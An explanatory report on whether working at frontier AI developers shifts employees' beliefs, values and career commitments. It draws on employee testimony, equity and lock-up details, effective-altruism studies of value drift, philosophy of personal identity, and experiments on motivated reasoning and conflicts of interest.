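# How working at a frontier AI developer changes employees' values, beliefs and career commitments

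## Who frontier AI developers hire, and the worry about working for them

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Many people at these companies believe the technology could do enormous harm, including causing human extinction, and some took the job for that reason, hoping to make the technology safer. Career advisers and former employees worry that within a few years the job may change employees' beliefs, aims and limits on what they will do, even if they have met no argument that would justify the change. Direct evidence on whether this happens is mostly testimony, so this report also relies heavily on experiments from other workplaces.

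### The companies and the jobs

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good through their work, defines frontier AI companies as those that have produced the most capable models so far and seem likely to keep doing so (*Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, 2023). When it revised this career guide in August 2024, it listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as frontier companies, with Mistral and xAI as contenders.

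Frontier AI developers are now very large businesses. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, about fourteen times as much as a year earlier, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. Anthropic reported $17.0 billion for the third quarter alone. Its staff is small for a company of that size, with about 5,300 people at the end of September, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026).

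Jobs at such a company differ widely in their effect on the danger. Safety roles aim to reduce it. They include research on getting models to act as people intend (alignment) or on working out what happens inside them (interpretability), writing the company's rules for releasing new models, and protecting trained models from thieves. Capabilities roles aim to make models more powerful. 80,000 Hours thinks that scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power, probably speeds up progress most, and that fine-tuning and building applications matter less. Sales, fundraising and communications are neither safety nor capabilities roles, but 80,000 Hours counts them as speeding up progress because they help the company succeed. It thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies speed up progress.

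The boundary between safety work and other work is sometimes blurry. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is widely regarded as an alignment technique, but it also made models more useful and so arguably sped up the whole field. People can also end up outside safety work without having planned to. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting different roles to people who applied for safety work, though this is hearsay and 80,000 Hours doesn't say how many cases it has heard of.

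### Why people who fear AI help to build it

Someone who thinks AI could end in catastrophe has an obvious reason not to work for a frontier developer, and 80,000 Hours endorses a rule of thumb against work whose main effect is to speed up AI development. The usual reason to join anyway is access to the strongest models, the computing power to experiment on them, and many of the best collaborators. People who write the rules for releasing models also do it better when they work near the people and systems those rules govern.

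Another reason to join a frontier developer is the hope of influencing the rest of the industry. In 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which commits it to stricter safety measures for more capable models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced comparable documents within about a year, and 80,000 Hours thinks this was partly due to Anthropic's example. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit.

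The race argument is that a careful company should build dangerous AI because a less careful one otherwise will. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) illustrates how staff use it. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years of research into training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

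Two people who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Another team leader wrote that more senior employees are more concerned, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Two months earlier, more than 1,300 employees of several frontier developers had signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

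All of this comes from people who chose to speak, so it doesn't show what share of staff feel the same way. Anthropic alone employs four times as many people as signed the letter. But the evidence counts against the crudest version of the worry, that people stop being afraid once they join.

### Effective altruism

Some people come to these jobs through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out what helps others most and then do it, with their donations or their careers. Many of them concluded that AI is among the most pressing dangers, and the movement's institutions helped people act on that conclusion. 80,000 Hours, which grew out of the movement, suggests frontier developers as employers in several of its career reviews. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* recounts that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called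 Coefficient Giving, was funding AI safety work before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

Seven OpenAI employees left to start Anthropic in 2021, partly because of differing views on safety. Anthropic was founded as a company, not as an effective altruism project, but it has close ties to the movement. Ben Mann, a co-founder, published a post in 2019 on why he identified as an effective altruist. Two other co-founders, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, have signed a public pledge to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. In early 2026, nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined.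 The Amodeis have nonetheless distanced themselves from the movement.

These ties also affect how to read the sources. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours and the primary funder of Transformer, as both disclose. So a fair amount of the public discussion about whether to work at Anthropic comes from organisations connected to its president, directly or through one intermediary. Even so, 80,000 Hours does not simply promote these jobs, and its verdict on them is "it's complicated".

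### Salary, shares and when staff can sell

Staff at these companies earn high salaries and usually receive equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to shares. These rights are mostly options or restricted stock units. An option lets the employee buy a share later at a price K set in advance. If the share then trades at P, the option is worth P − K, or nothing if P is below K. A restricted stock unit is a promise of the share itself, so it is worth P.

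Employees do not own their equity on the first day. It vests, which means they gain the right to keep it gradually, on a schedule. Suppose a grant of 4,000 restricted stock units vests evenly over four years. Someone who leaves after eighteen months keeps 1,500 and forfeits 2,500. At $83 a share, the price at which Anthropic went public, leaving would cost that person $207,500, or twice that if the share price doubled. Pay that rewards staying is commonly called "golden handcuffs". 80,000 Hours observes that pay at these companies often works this way, at least for the first few years, and that some people leave later than they think they should.

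Employees cannot sell vested shares on a public market while the company is private, so they have to wait for an occasion such as a tender offer, in which buyers offer to purchase shares from existing holders at a set price. Anthropic opened a tender offer in February 2026, less than two weeks after a funding round that valued the company at $380 billion, and let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. Buyers reportedly struggled to find employees willing to sell. Transformer took this as a sign that many staff thought the shares were worth more than the offer price.

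They have been right about that so far. Anthropic filed confidentially for a public listing in June 2026. It was reportedly aiming for October, but its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. According to Anthropic (2026), the offering came to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion; existing stockholders sold about 24 million of those shares and the company sold the rest. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes it as the largest initial public offering in history. The shares closed the first day at $97, which valued the company at about $1.3 trillion, according to Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026).

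The price has fluctuated widely since. It was $88.30 a day later and about $113 on the morning of 2 December, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026). At the December price, the company's 13.4 billion outstanding shares are worth roughly $1.5 trillion, about four times its February valuation.

How much of this belongs to the staff? EconoTimes took the 1.77 billion shares under outstanding options and the 1.03 billion under restricted stock units, multiplied by $83, and got $232.5 billion, or about $43.9 million per employee. That average needs some care:

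- It is a gross figure. It does not subtract the price that option holders must pay for their shares, and it takes no account of tax.
- It hides the spread between people. Someone who joined in the early years presumably holds far more than someone who joined last summer.
- It leaves out any shares that staff already own outright, which pushes in the other direction.

Most of this wealth is still out of reach. After a listing, existing holders are usually under a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a certain time. Dina reported that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first trading day. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lays out the schedule from the prospectus:

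| Date | Shares that holders may begin to sell |
| --- | --- |
| First trading day, 19 November 2026 | up to 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Shortly after the results for 2026 | 1.7 billion |

The first batch of shares released for sale belonged to current and former employees, consultants, officers and directors other than the founders. Later batches also include a class of shares held mainly by Anthropic's business partners. More shares are released after each earnings report over the next year, until every holder is free to sell. In early December 2026, an Anthropic employee can look up the exact value of her shares at any time during the trading day but cannot yet sell most of them.

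OpenAI is still private. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, at a valuation of roughly $850 billion after a $122 billion funding round, but said it had not decided to list (Richmond, 2026, *Sam Altman's OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO, Eyes $850+ Billion Valuation*). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the listing would come in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). By September the timeline had slipped towards 2027 and the target valuation was above $1 trillion, according to Nolan. Google DeepMind, by contrast, belongs to Alphabet, whose shares have traded publicly since 2004.

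### The worry in its plainest form

80,000 Hours raises the worry while discussing how a job affects a person's character. Some of the people it consulted warned against working for frontier developers because of the risk of "changing your mind, not for reasons you would endorse", merely through the influence of the people around you. Elsewhere in the guide, it says money might also make it harder to think objectively about the risks.

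80,000 Hours warns that people who join a leading AI company may come to take the dangers of AI less seriously. It doesn't expect a complete reversal, since the companies are at least somewhat concerned about the dangers themselves. It also acknowledges that colleagues can change a person's mind with good arguments, in which case the person's beliefs have improved. The change does harm only if the newcomer was right that the company took the dangers too lightly. The warning is based on the opinion of some unnamed people with relevant expertise about what could happen, and 80,000 Hours does not say how often it does.

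Whether frontier AI companies do good or harm overall is a separate question from whether working at one changes an employee's views. An employee could lose a well-founded view through imitation and habit at a company that makes the world safer on balance, or spend ten years at a company that does great harm without changing her mind about anything. The main case for harm is that most jobs at these companies bring very powerful AI closer and so leave everyone less time to make it safe. Against this, some argue that delay now might let computing power accumulate, making later progress faster and more dangerous, and that an unusually responsible company that moved quickly might reduce the risk from less cautious ones. People who care about AI risk disagree sharply about how to weigh these arguments.

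Two researchers might both join Anthropic thinking that the race argument is an excuse, and both accept it two years later. One studied what the competitors were doing and found them as reckless as her colleagues had said. The other had lunch every day with people who accepted the argument, and at some point forgot that he had ever doubted it. The worry is only about the second researcher, even though both now hold the same belief, do the same work and contribute equally to whatever good or harm the company does.

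## What counts as a change a person would not endorse

It takes some care to say exactly what went wrong with the researcher who came to accept the race argument over lunch, because people change their beliefs and values all the time, often for the better, and he may be right.

### Value drift and lifestyle drift

Effective altruists use the term "value drift" for something close to this. Savoie (2018), in *Empirical data on value drift*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defined it as people becoming less motivated over time to do altruistic things. By this definition, someone who switches to a different cause or a different way of helping has not drifted. Other writers use the term for any change in values, including a change towards altruism. Marisa Jurczyk (2020), in *A Qualitative Analysis of Value Drift in EA*, mentions both uses and mostly keeps to a narrow one, a shift away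 from the values of effective altruism. The narrow meaning is relevant here, as a change in what a person cares about that weakens her earlier altruistic aims.

Darius Meissner, another contributor to the forum, distinguished value drift from lifestyle drift in 2018 and restated the distinction in *Is value drift net-positive, net-negative, or neither?* (2019), a discussion thread that Jurczyk started. Value drift is a change in values or motivation, while lifestyle drift is a change in external circumstances that makes unchanged values harder to act on. His examples of lifestyle drift include buying a larger house and having a fancier wedding. An AI researcher has undergone lifestyle drift if she still wants to leave for a nonprofit but has taken on a mortgage that only her present salary can cover.

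Jurczyk also distinguishes hierarchical changes, in which a person keeps all her values but ranks them differently, from transformative changes, in which she gains or loses a value. A second distinction is between abstract values, such as happiness, and concrete ones, such as animal welfare or preventing human extinction. An employee who joined an AI company to prevent extinction, and now cares only about curing diseases with AI, has lost a concrete value but kept the abstract one of helping people. If she still cares about extinction but now cares more about her team's standing in the company, she has reordered her values without losing any.

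Values also differ from beliefs about what is valuable. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, borrows Samuel Scheffler's account of valuing. To value something, a person must believe that it is good, respond emotionally to it, see it as giving her reasons to act, and feel that all of this is warranted. Callard believes that opera is valuable but doesn't value it, and her friends would be baffled if she flew to Germany to hear some. Similarly, an employee could still sincerely believe that AI safety matters after she has stopped valuing it.

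Behaviour alone rarely reveals which of these things has happened. Suppose a safety researcher moves, after three years, to a team that trains larger models. There are several possible explanations:

- Her factual beliefs changed. She now thinks the models are less dangerous than she used to, or that a competitor would do the same work anyway.
- Her plan changed. She fears the same things as before, but expects to have more influence over safety from inside the new team.
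- Her circumstances changed. She has a second child, and the new team pays better.
- Her values changed. She cares less about the danger, or more about something else.

The worry that 80,000 Hours raised is about how a change came about, whatever changed. The term "value drift" doesn't quite fit that worry because it covers only changes in values. The researcher who picked up the race argument at lunch may care about humanity's survival as much as he ever did. Plenty of value drift is also harmless or good.

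### Whose approval counts

A person endorses a change on reflection if they would approve of it after informed and careful thought about how it happened. In Jurczyk's thread, a commenter called Larks sorted value changes similarly. We would endorse some changes given our present values, such as noticing that two values conflict and deciding which should come first. Others are random (a head injury), adversarial (years of propaganda) or self-deceptive, as when someone subconsciously realises that an opinion carries status and adopts it for that reason. Larks thought that the endorsed kind is rare, and that most changes that look like it are really propaganda or self-deception. Larks offered no evidence, but if this is even partly true, the reasons people give for their own changes are a poor guide to which kind they are.

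The main difficulty with the test is deciding whose approval counts. If the earlier self decides, any change that self would have rejected fails the test, even a bigot becoming tolerant. If the later self decides, that self will judge the change by the values it produced. As Jurczyk points out, people more or less have to think that their own values are good, since values are by definition what they consider important.

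It is hard to avoid this problem by stepping back from one's values. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*, imagines someone who has exactly three values, V1, V2 and V3, and who wonders whether V1 is worth having. If she judges this using all her values, V1 will influence the answer. She could instead ask whether a person who valued only V2 and V3 ought to value V1 as well. But she is not that person, so the answer doesn't settle what she should value.

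A person who knows the whole history of the change seems like a better judge of it than either her earlier self or a later self who doesn't know that history. But she still has to judge by some set of values, and knowing the history doesn't determine which set she should use.

### The case for the earlier self

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse even if he asks her himself, which he does in middle age. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist, and should regard the man who asks as "his corrupted later self".

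The wife might refuse because she thinks something is clouding his judgement. If a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, he can't cancel the promise by begging for one, because addiction clouds his judgement. Extreme stress or pain could have the same effect. But Parfit notes that most of us think a man of sound mind can always release other people from their promises to him, whatever he told them earlier. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order, but then orders a retreat, they should retreat.

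So if the husband is of sound mind, the wife needs another reason to refuse, and Parfit's theory of personal identity offers one. He thinks that being the same person over time consists only in psychological links such as memories, intentions and lasting character traits. These links come in degrees, and when they become weak enough, it can be natural to speak of an earlier and a later self, as historians divide Russia's past into the Empire and the Soviet Union. The wife can then say that she made her promise to the young man, who is no longer there to release her from it.

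Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replied that treating the middle-aged husband as a different self undermines the young man's plan too. Parfit finds it plausible that one self cannot bind another by a promise, but if the husband is a different self, the estates belong to him and the young man had no right to sign them away. Beck also points out that the husband has kept many of his memories, traits and projects. His wife made her promise to all of him, not only to the socialist in him, so he keeps some right to release her. She has presumably changed over twenty years as well, and if promises lapse when one self replaces another, it isn't clear that the couple are still married.

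These objections look strong, and they are stronger when the change comes from a job. Few people change as much in four years at a company as the Russian did in twenty, and it would be odd to say that a safety researcher ceased to exist when she moved to the sales team. The point about clouded judgement still holds, because it doesn't depend on the idea of successive selves.

Parfit says that the ideals fade, but not how. In an earlier version of the example, in *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973), the young man speaks only of "his later self". The word "corrupted" appears in the 1984 version, supported only by the young man's own opinion. Suppose that the Russian had spent those years studying farming and had concluded that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders within a year. He would then have the same aims as before and a new factual belief, and his wife would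 be unreasonable to refuse him. Suppose instead that twenty years of dinners with other landowners had made the peasants easy to forget. She would then have a decent case for refusing, and could make it without denying that he is the same man. An employee might copy the Russian's method, for example by pledging away shares before they vest, but she would still need to know which of her later changes of mind to resist.

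### The case for the later self

An earlier self may also be a bad judge because she doesn't know what she is judging. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could learn only by having it, and changes her core preferences, her goals or the way she lives. Paul's main example is becoming a parent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains, someone deciding whether to have a child doesn't know what it will be like or what she will want afterwards.

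Taking a job at an AI company could count as a transformative experience even though the change would be gradual. Paul discusses love, which can transform two people through a series of coffees and dinners, none of which is transformative alone. *Expanding transformative experience* (2019) argues that many transformative experiences build up over long periods. But Paul's critics reply that even future parents can learn a good deal in advance, for instance by caring for a much younger sibling. A job seems easier to learn about in advance than parenthood, and an applicant can talk to people who already have a similar one. She probably can't learn from them how she will rank her priorities after four years.

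Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, thinks that people can still choose rationally in such cases. They should find out how other people's preferences changed after the same experience, and then combine the values of their past, present and future selves, giving a weight to each. A toy example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose an applicant now puts a value of −10 on working in a capabilities role, and that after four years in the role she would put it at +10. If her present self gets weight w and her future self gets 1 − w, the total is

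−10w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 20w,

so she should take the job if w is below one half and turn it down if w is above one half. The calculation has only moved the question of whose verdict counts into the choice of w. And the more weight the future self gets, the more attractive it becomes to join a company that reliably makes its employees content with whatever they are doing. Paul objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves like other people, when the problem was how she could see them as herself.

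Callard has a better argument for sometimes trusting the later self. When she began a doctorate in classics, she could not have said clearly what was good about a classicist's life, because only someone who already loves the texts can see it properly. She uses the word "aspiration" for working to acquire a value that one cannot yet fully appreciate. The aspirant treats the person she is trying to become as the authority, and tries to learn to see things as that person would. Nobody could do this if the earlier self's judgment always took priority.

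Callard separates aspiration from self-cultivation, in which a person changes herself to serve values she already has. Her example is giving up vegetarianism to be a good guest to her relatives in Hungary, who cooked with meat. Other changes merely happen to people, such as losing an accent over years abroad. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Callard considers a change a person's own work if they changed in response to what they saw as reasons for being in the new condition.

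For employees of AI companies, this criterion is more useful than counting selves because it concerns how the change happened. It also gives sensible results for changes that people expect. In a footnote, Callard considers someone who expects a job to make her jaded and cynical, and who takes it only if she thinks the good she can do outweighs that drawback. She may not like what she becomes, but she accepted the change for a reason.

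But the later self needs more than satisfaction with the result to earn this trust. Callard's aspirant knows that her grasp of the new value is weak, and she works to improve it. An employee who never set out to love building larger models, but one day notices that he does, could also say that he finally sees what he had been missing. Callard also assumes that all the changes she discusses are for the better, so her account isn't meant to distinguish improvement from corruption.

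### When the job shapes the approval too

*Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) defines adaptive preferences as those people form by unconsciously adjusting what they want to what they can get. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. He stopped wanting them because he believed he couldn't have them, so his preference is a poor justification for keeping them from him. Elster used this point to criticize the utilitarian view that society should aim to satisfy people's wants, which implies that denying the fox the grapes does him no harm. Similarly, if an employee stops wanting AI development to slow down because she has concluded that nothing she does could slow it, her new preference is no evidence that a slowdown would be bad.

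Some adjustment of this sort is healthy. Elster contrasts the fox with people who deliberately teach themselves to want what they can have, which he calls character planning. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) finds Elster's explanations of the difference unsatisfactory. The difference can't just be that the fox's change is unconscious, since most people don't consciously plan their desire for food or sleep, and nobody thinks those desires are a problem.

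It is also not enough for people to approve of their preferences when they reflect on them. Colburn borrows a case from Marilyn Friedman in which a woman has been brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she had no such disobedient desires. On reflection, she favours obedience, yet her reluctance seems more truly her own.

This is a serious problem for any test of endorsement, because the woman's upbringing produced her standards along with her habits. A workplace could have the same effect. An employee who has learned from his colleagues to see his old fears as immature will, on reflection, approve of having lost them.

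Colburn argues that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, meaning that the person cannot be aware of what truly explains the preference. The fox could hardly go on finding the grapes sour if he knew he did so only because they were out of reach. This suggests a more definite job for the informed self. She learns how her change came about and sees whether it persists once she knows. If it doesn't, it fails the test, and applying the test doesn't require finding a neutral set of values first. A belief that fails might still be true, since true beliefs can have bad origins. Friedman's case remains awkward, because the wife might know exactly how her upbringing shaped her and approve of that as well. So the test will catch some bad changes and miss others, most likely those deep enough to alter the person's standards.

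### Three employees

Three invented people illustrate how well this approach works. Ruth joined a frontier developer convinced that its safety tests would miss most dangerous behaviour. In her second year she planted 200 faults in models, and the tests caught 180 of them. She now thinks the tests are fairly good. She would clearly endorse this change of factual belief, because she would have accepted the same result two years ago, and learning how she came to change her mind only makes her more confident. One could still ask whether the planted faults resembled real ones, but that is an ordinary question about evidence.

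Tom used to say at the weekly meeting that the release schedule left too little time for testing. Nobody argued with him, but people sighed and the meeting ran over, and after six months he stopped bringing it up. At that point only his behaviour had changed, and he would still have said the same thing in private. A year later, he no longer thinks the schedule is a problem. He can't name anything that persuaded him, and when he looks back he finds only that the worry became tiresome. Tom's change fails the test, and would fail it even if the schedule were fine.

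Ines took a safety role and regarded the training of ever larger models as a regrettable part of the business. She later moved to the team that trains them, and now she enjoys the work because the problems are hard, she is good at solving them, and she likes the people. This may not be value drift, because she could have gained a value without giving anything up. One test is whether she would leave if she became convinced that her team's work was making a catastrophe more likely. If so, her priorities haven't changed, but if she would stay, she now ranks enjoyment above safety, which is a hierarchical drift in Jurczyk's terms.

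Even then the test may not give a clear answer. The earlier Ines would be dismayed, but the present Ines can know exactly how the change happened (interesting work, good company) and not mind, because none of it was covert. Someone who gives the earlier self some authority will say this is what 80,000 Hours warned about, and someone who doesn't will say she found a job she likes. Her case, unlike Ruth's and Tom's, depends on settling that disagreement.

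### How often committed altruists drift

The available evidence on how common drift is comes from small, informal studies of effective altruists, and neither of the two main ones is about AI companies. Savoie listed the people he had met in his first year in the movement, about five years earlier. He included those who had considered themselves effective altruists for at least six months, had taken a concrete step such as a donation pledge, and had stayed in touch well enough for him to know what became of them. He divided them into "50%" and "10%" groups, labels that roughly indicate how large a part altruism played in their lives, not just the share of income they gave.

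| Group | People | Still at that level after five years | Share who fell below it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "50%" | 16 | 9 | 44% |
| "10%" | 22 | 8 | 64% |
| Both | 38 | 17 | 55% |

If people drop out at a steady rate, a loss of 55% in five years is about 15% a year. Savoie wrote that roughly 30% of the more dedicated group drifted, against 60% of the others, but his own counts give 44% and 64%. With groups this small, that gap could easily be due to chance. Most of those who drifted had been very confident that they wouldn't. Their reasons often involved starting work, changing city or employer, marrying or having children.

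The sample consists of Savoie's acquaintances, and he thought this probably made drift look rarer than it is, since he tended to stay friends with the more dedicated people. A commenter found less drift using public information about the Centre for Effective Altruism's original 2011 team. About 75% of its 17 members were still highly dedicated six and a half years later, a loss of roughly 4% a year. The commenter seems to have counted four people whose activities they didn't know as no longer dedicated, and one of the four later went back to work at the Centre. Others objected that founders are unusually likely to stay dedicated.

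A more basic objection is that Savoie measured changes in what people did and called them changes in values. One commenter, who had recently had a baby, wrote that other effective altruists kept assuming she had stopped caring about her impact, which was untrue and hurtful. Savoie agreed that changed values and changed actions differ, and said he had used "value drift" to cover both. So his 55% includes an unknown amount of lifestyle drift.

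Jurczyk's interviews are better evidence of why people drift than of how often they do. For her undergraduate thesis, *Value drift in the effective altruism movement* (2019), she interviewed 18 effective altruists and looked for common themes. Three said they had drifted away from the movement's values, though none had left it. One blamed conflict with other members, another blamed burnout, and the third blamed burnout combined with moving away from a city with an active group. Fifteen of the 18 said losing their connection to the community would, in some way, make them stop being effective altruists. Nine thought they themselves were unlikely to drift.

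The interviews cannot show how common drift is, because people who had drifted far were unlikely to volunteer for an hour-long interview about it. Jurczyk tried to correct for this by asking participants to refer people who had withdrawn or left. Only two of the people referred agreed to an interview, and both were still substantially involved.

Jurczyk's participants worked at effective altruist organisations, earned money in order to donate it ("earning to give"), or were students. All three who had drifted were earning to give, but none of them connected the drift with their careers. It is hard to say what this implies for Anthropic employees, who may have more committed altruists around them than most of her participants did, but also many colleagues who are not committed altruists.

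Neither study applied anything like the endorsement test. One of Jurczyk's interviewees reported being glad to have drifted, having come to value health and sanity more because it is hard to get anything done without them. A count like Savoie's might not distinguish that person from Tom.

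## How pay and company shares affect judgement

An employee who holds shares in an AI company gets richer when the company does well, so she has a reason to hope that its models are safe enough to sell. Hoping for a conclusion can change how a person weighs the evidence for it, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. The best evidence comes from experiments on lawsuits, company valuations and elections, and there is also some testimony from employees of AI companies.

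Money can also change what an employee does without changing what she believes. She might know that a model needs another month of testing but say nothing because a delay would cost her $50,000. Motivated reasoning is harder to detect, because she would sincerely believe that the model is ready. In both cases she has a conflict of interest, meaning a personal stake that could bias a judgement other people trust her to make.

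### How a stake changes an inquiry

Suppose Leila has to decide whether a new model is too good at hacking to release, and her company shares will rise in value if it is released. Her stake could lead her to choose tests the last model passed, since those may be the first that come to mind. She might look for bugs in a test only when its results suggest the model is dangerous. She might also stop testing once she gets a reassuring answer, because the job then feels finished.

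Each of these steps is defensible on its own, because tests do have bugs and careful people check surprising results. The damage comes from checking only unwelcome results. Suppose the model is too dangerous, and each run of the test has an independent 70% chance of revealing it.

- If Leila runs the test once, she wrongly clears the model 30% of the time.
- If she reruns it after every bad result, up to three runs in all, and stops at the first good one, she wrongly clears it 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% of the time.
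- If she always does three runs and goes with the majority, she wrongly clears it about 22% of the time.

Stopping at the first good result more than doubles her error rate, even though she hasn't lied and can give a reason for every rerun. She would probably remember the testing as unusually thorough.

### Taking a side in a lawsuit

Experimenters can test this by assigning people a side at random, so that the two sides don't differ beforehand. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes a 1993 experiment in which 160 students read the same file about a motorcycle accident, half as the injured plaintiff and half as the defendant. The plaintiffs predicted that a judge would award $14,527 more than the defendants predicted, and the settlement they considered fair was $17,709 higher. Both gaps are large compared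 with the actual award of $30,560. Each side also remembered more of the arguments in its own favour.

That result leaves open whether the students read the file differently or just argued for their side afterwards. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, tested this by varying when people learned their side. Everyone read 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case and predicted the judge's award, earning a $1 bonus if they came within $5,000 of it. They then had 30 minutes to negotiate a settlement. Some learned their side before they started reading, and others only after they had written down their predictions. The idea, as Autor (2006) explains in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, is that people can more easily take in information in a biased way than change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

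Pairs who knew their sides from the start settled less often. But Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. They counted this as a successful replication, although their Bayesian analysis assigned most of the credibility to a model with no effect. The effect of timing may well be real, but the original estimate of its size is unreliable.

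Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave the same case to 98 business students and asked half of them to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Without the list, the two sides' predictions differed by $21,783 on average and 35% of pairs failed to settle. With it, the gap was $4,676 and 4% failed to settle. This suggests that people can see the weaknesses in their own case but don't look for them unless asked. In earlier work, the same researchers found that telling people about the bias made no difference, because people expected to find it only in their opponents.

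The same bias could affect employees of AI companies, because the evidence about AI risk is ambiguous and detailed, as the accident file was. But a plaintiff gains exactly what the defendant loses, while most AI employees don't see the public as an opponent. They also chose their employer. Real lawyers' predictions favour their own side too, but Spamann (2024) cautions that this may be because lawyers choose which side to work for. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, reads the evidence as showing that the bias generally persists despite experience on the job, so experience probably wouldn't remove it in AI employees either.

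An applicant who studied the case for worrying about AI before she considered working in the industry had no stake in the conclusion then, but she will have one when she reads the test results for every later model. If the timing experiment is a guide, her earlier beliefs may hold up fairly well while her reading of new evidence becomes biased, and in AI the new evidence soon matters more than what she read before she applied.

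### Private judgements of people paid to take a side

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on whether people who exaggerate for their side in public know better in private. In the first, 139 professional auditors read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The client was only imaginary, and the auditors had reason to be on their guard, because the consent form mentioned bias in its title and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had collapsed after a criminal conviction.

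The private judgements come from the other two experiments, whose participants were members of the public and students rather than auditors. In one, 112 people worked in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent advising each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. After giving their public advice, the agents wrote down what they truly thought the company was worth. Only the experimenter saw these estimates, and agents earned an extra $3 if theirs was within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. The sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents $9.8 million.

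The agents had some idea this was happening, but they badly underestimated it. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their private valuations by $0.13 million on average, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'.

Moore and colleagues also varied how the agents earned their money. Some got a flat $9, some got more if their client struck a better deal, and some hoped their client would reward them with up to $10 of future business. The agents' private valuations did not differ significantly between these arrangements. In the last experiment every agent received the flat fee, and having a client was still enough to produce the bias. The two sides' valuations were $16.5 million and $11.3 million.

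This suggests that paying safety staff in cash may not fix the problem. An evaluator on a fixed salary would still be working for a side, and she may spend a good deal of time explaining her employer's position to sceptical friends. But the experiment is weak evidence about how much large sums matter. It had only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, and those on commission earned 50 cents for each $1 million that the price moved in their client's favour, so $5 million in shares could still affect judgement.

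### Owning shares and changing one's politics

Two field experiments gave people financial assets at random, which is closer to paying staff in shares. Before Israel's 2015 election, Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave likely voters Israeli or Palestinian assets and rewarded them for trading over up to seven weeks. In *Valuing Peace* (2019) they report that this moved votes by a few percentage points towards parties more supportive of the peace process and softened opposition to concessions for peace. A single vote could not have raised the value of a voter's small portfolio, so people weren't just voting for their own profit.

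For *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (2021), Yotam Margalit and Shayo then gave people in England money to invest over six weeks. Those who invested in stocks moved to the right on questions about merit, personal responsibility and equality, as well as on policy. This result is more relevant to value drift because it concerns what people thought was fair.

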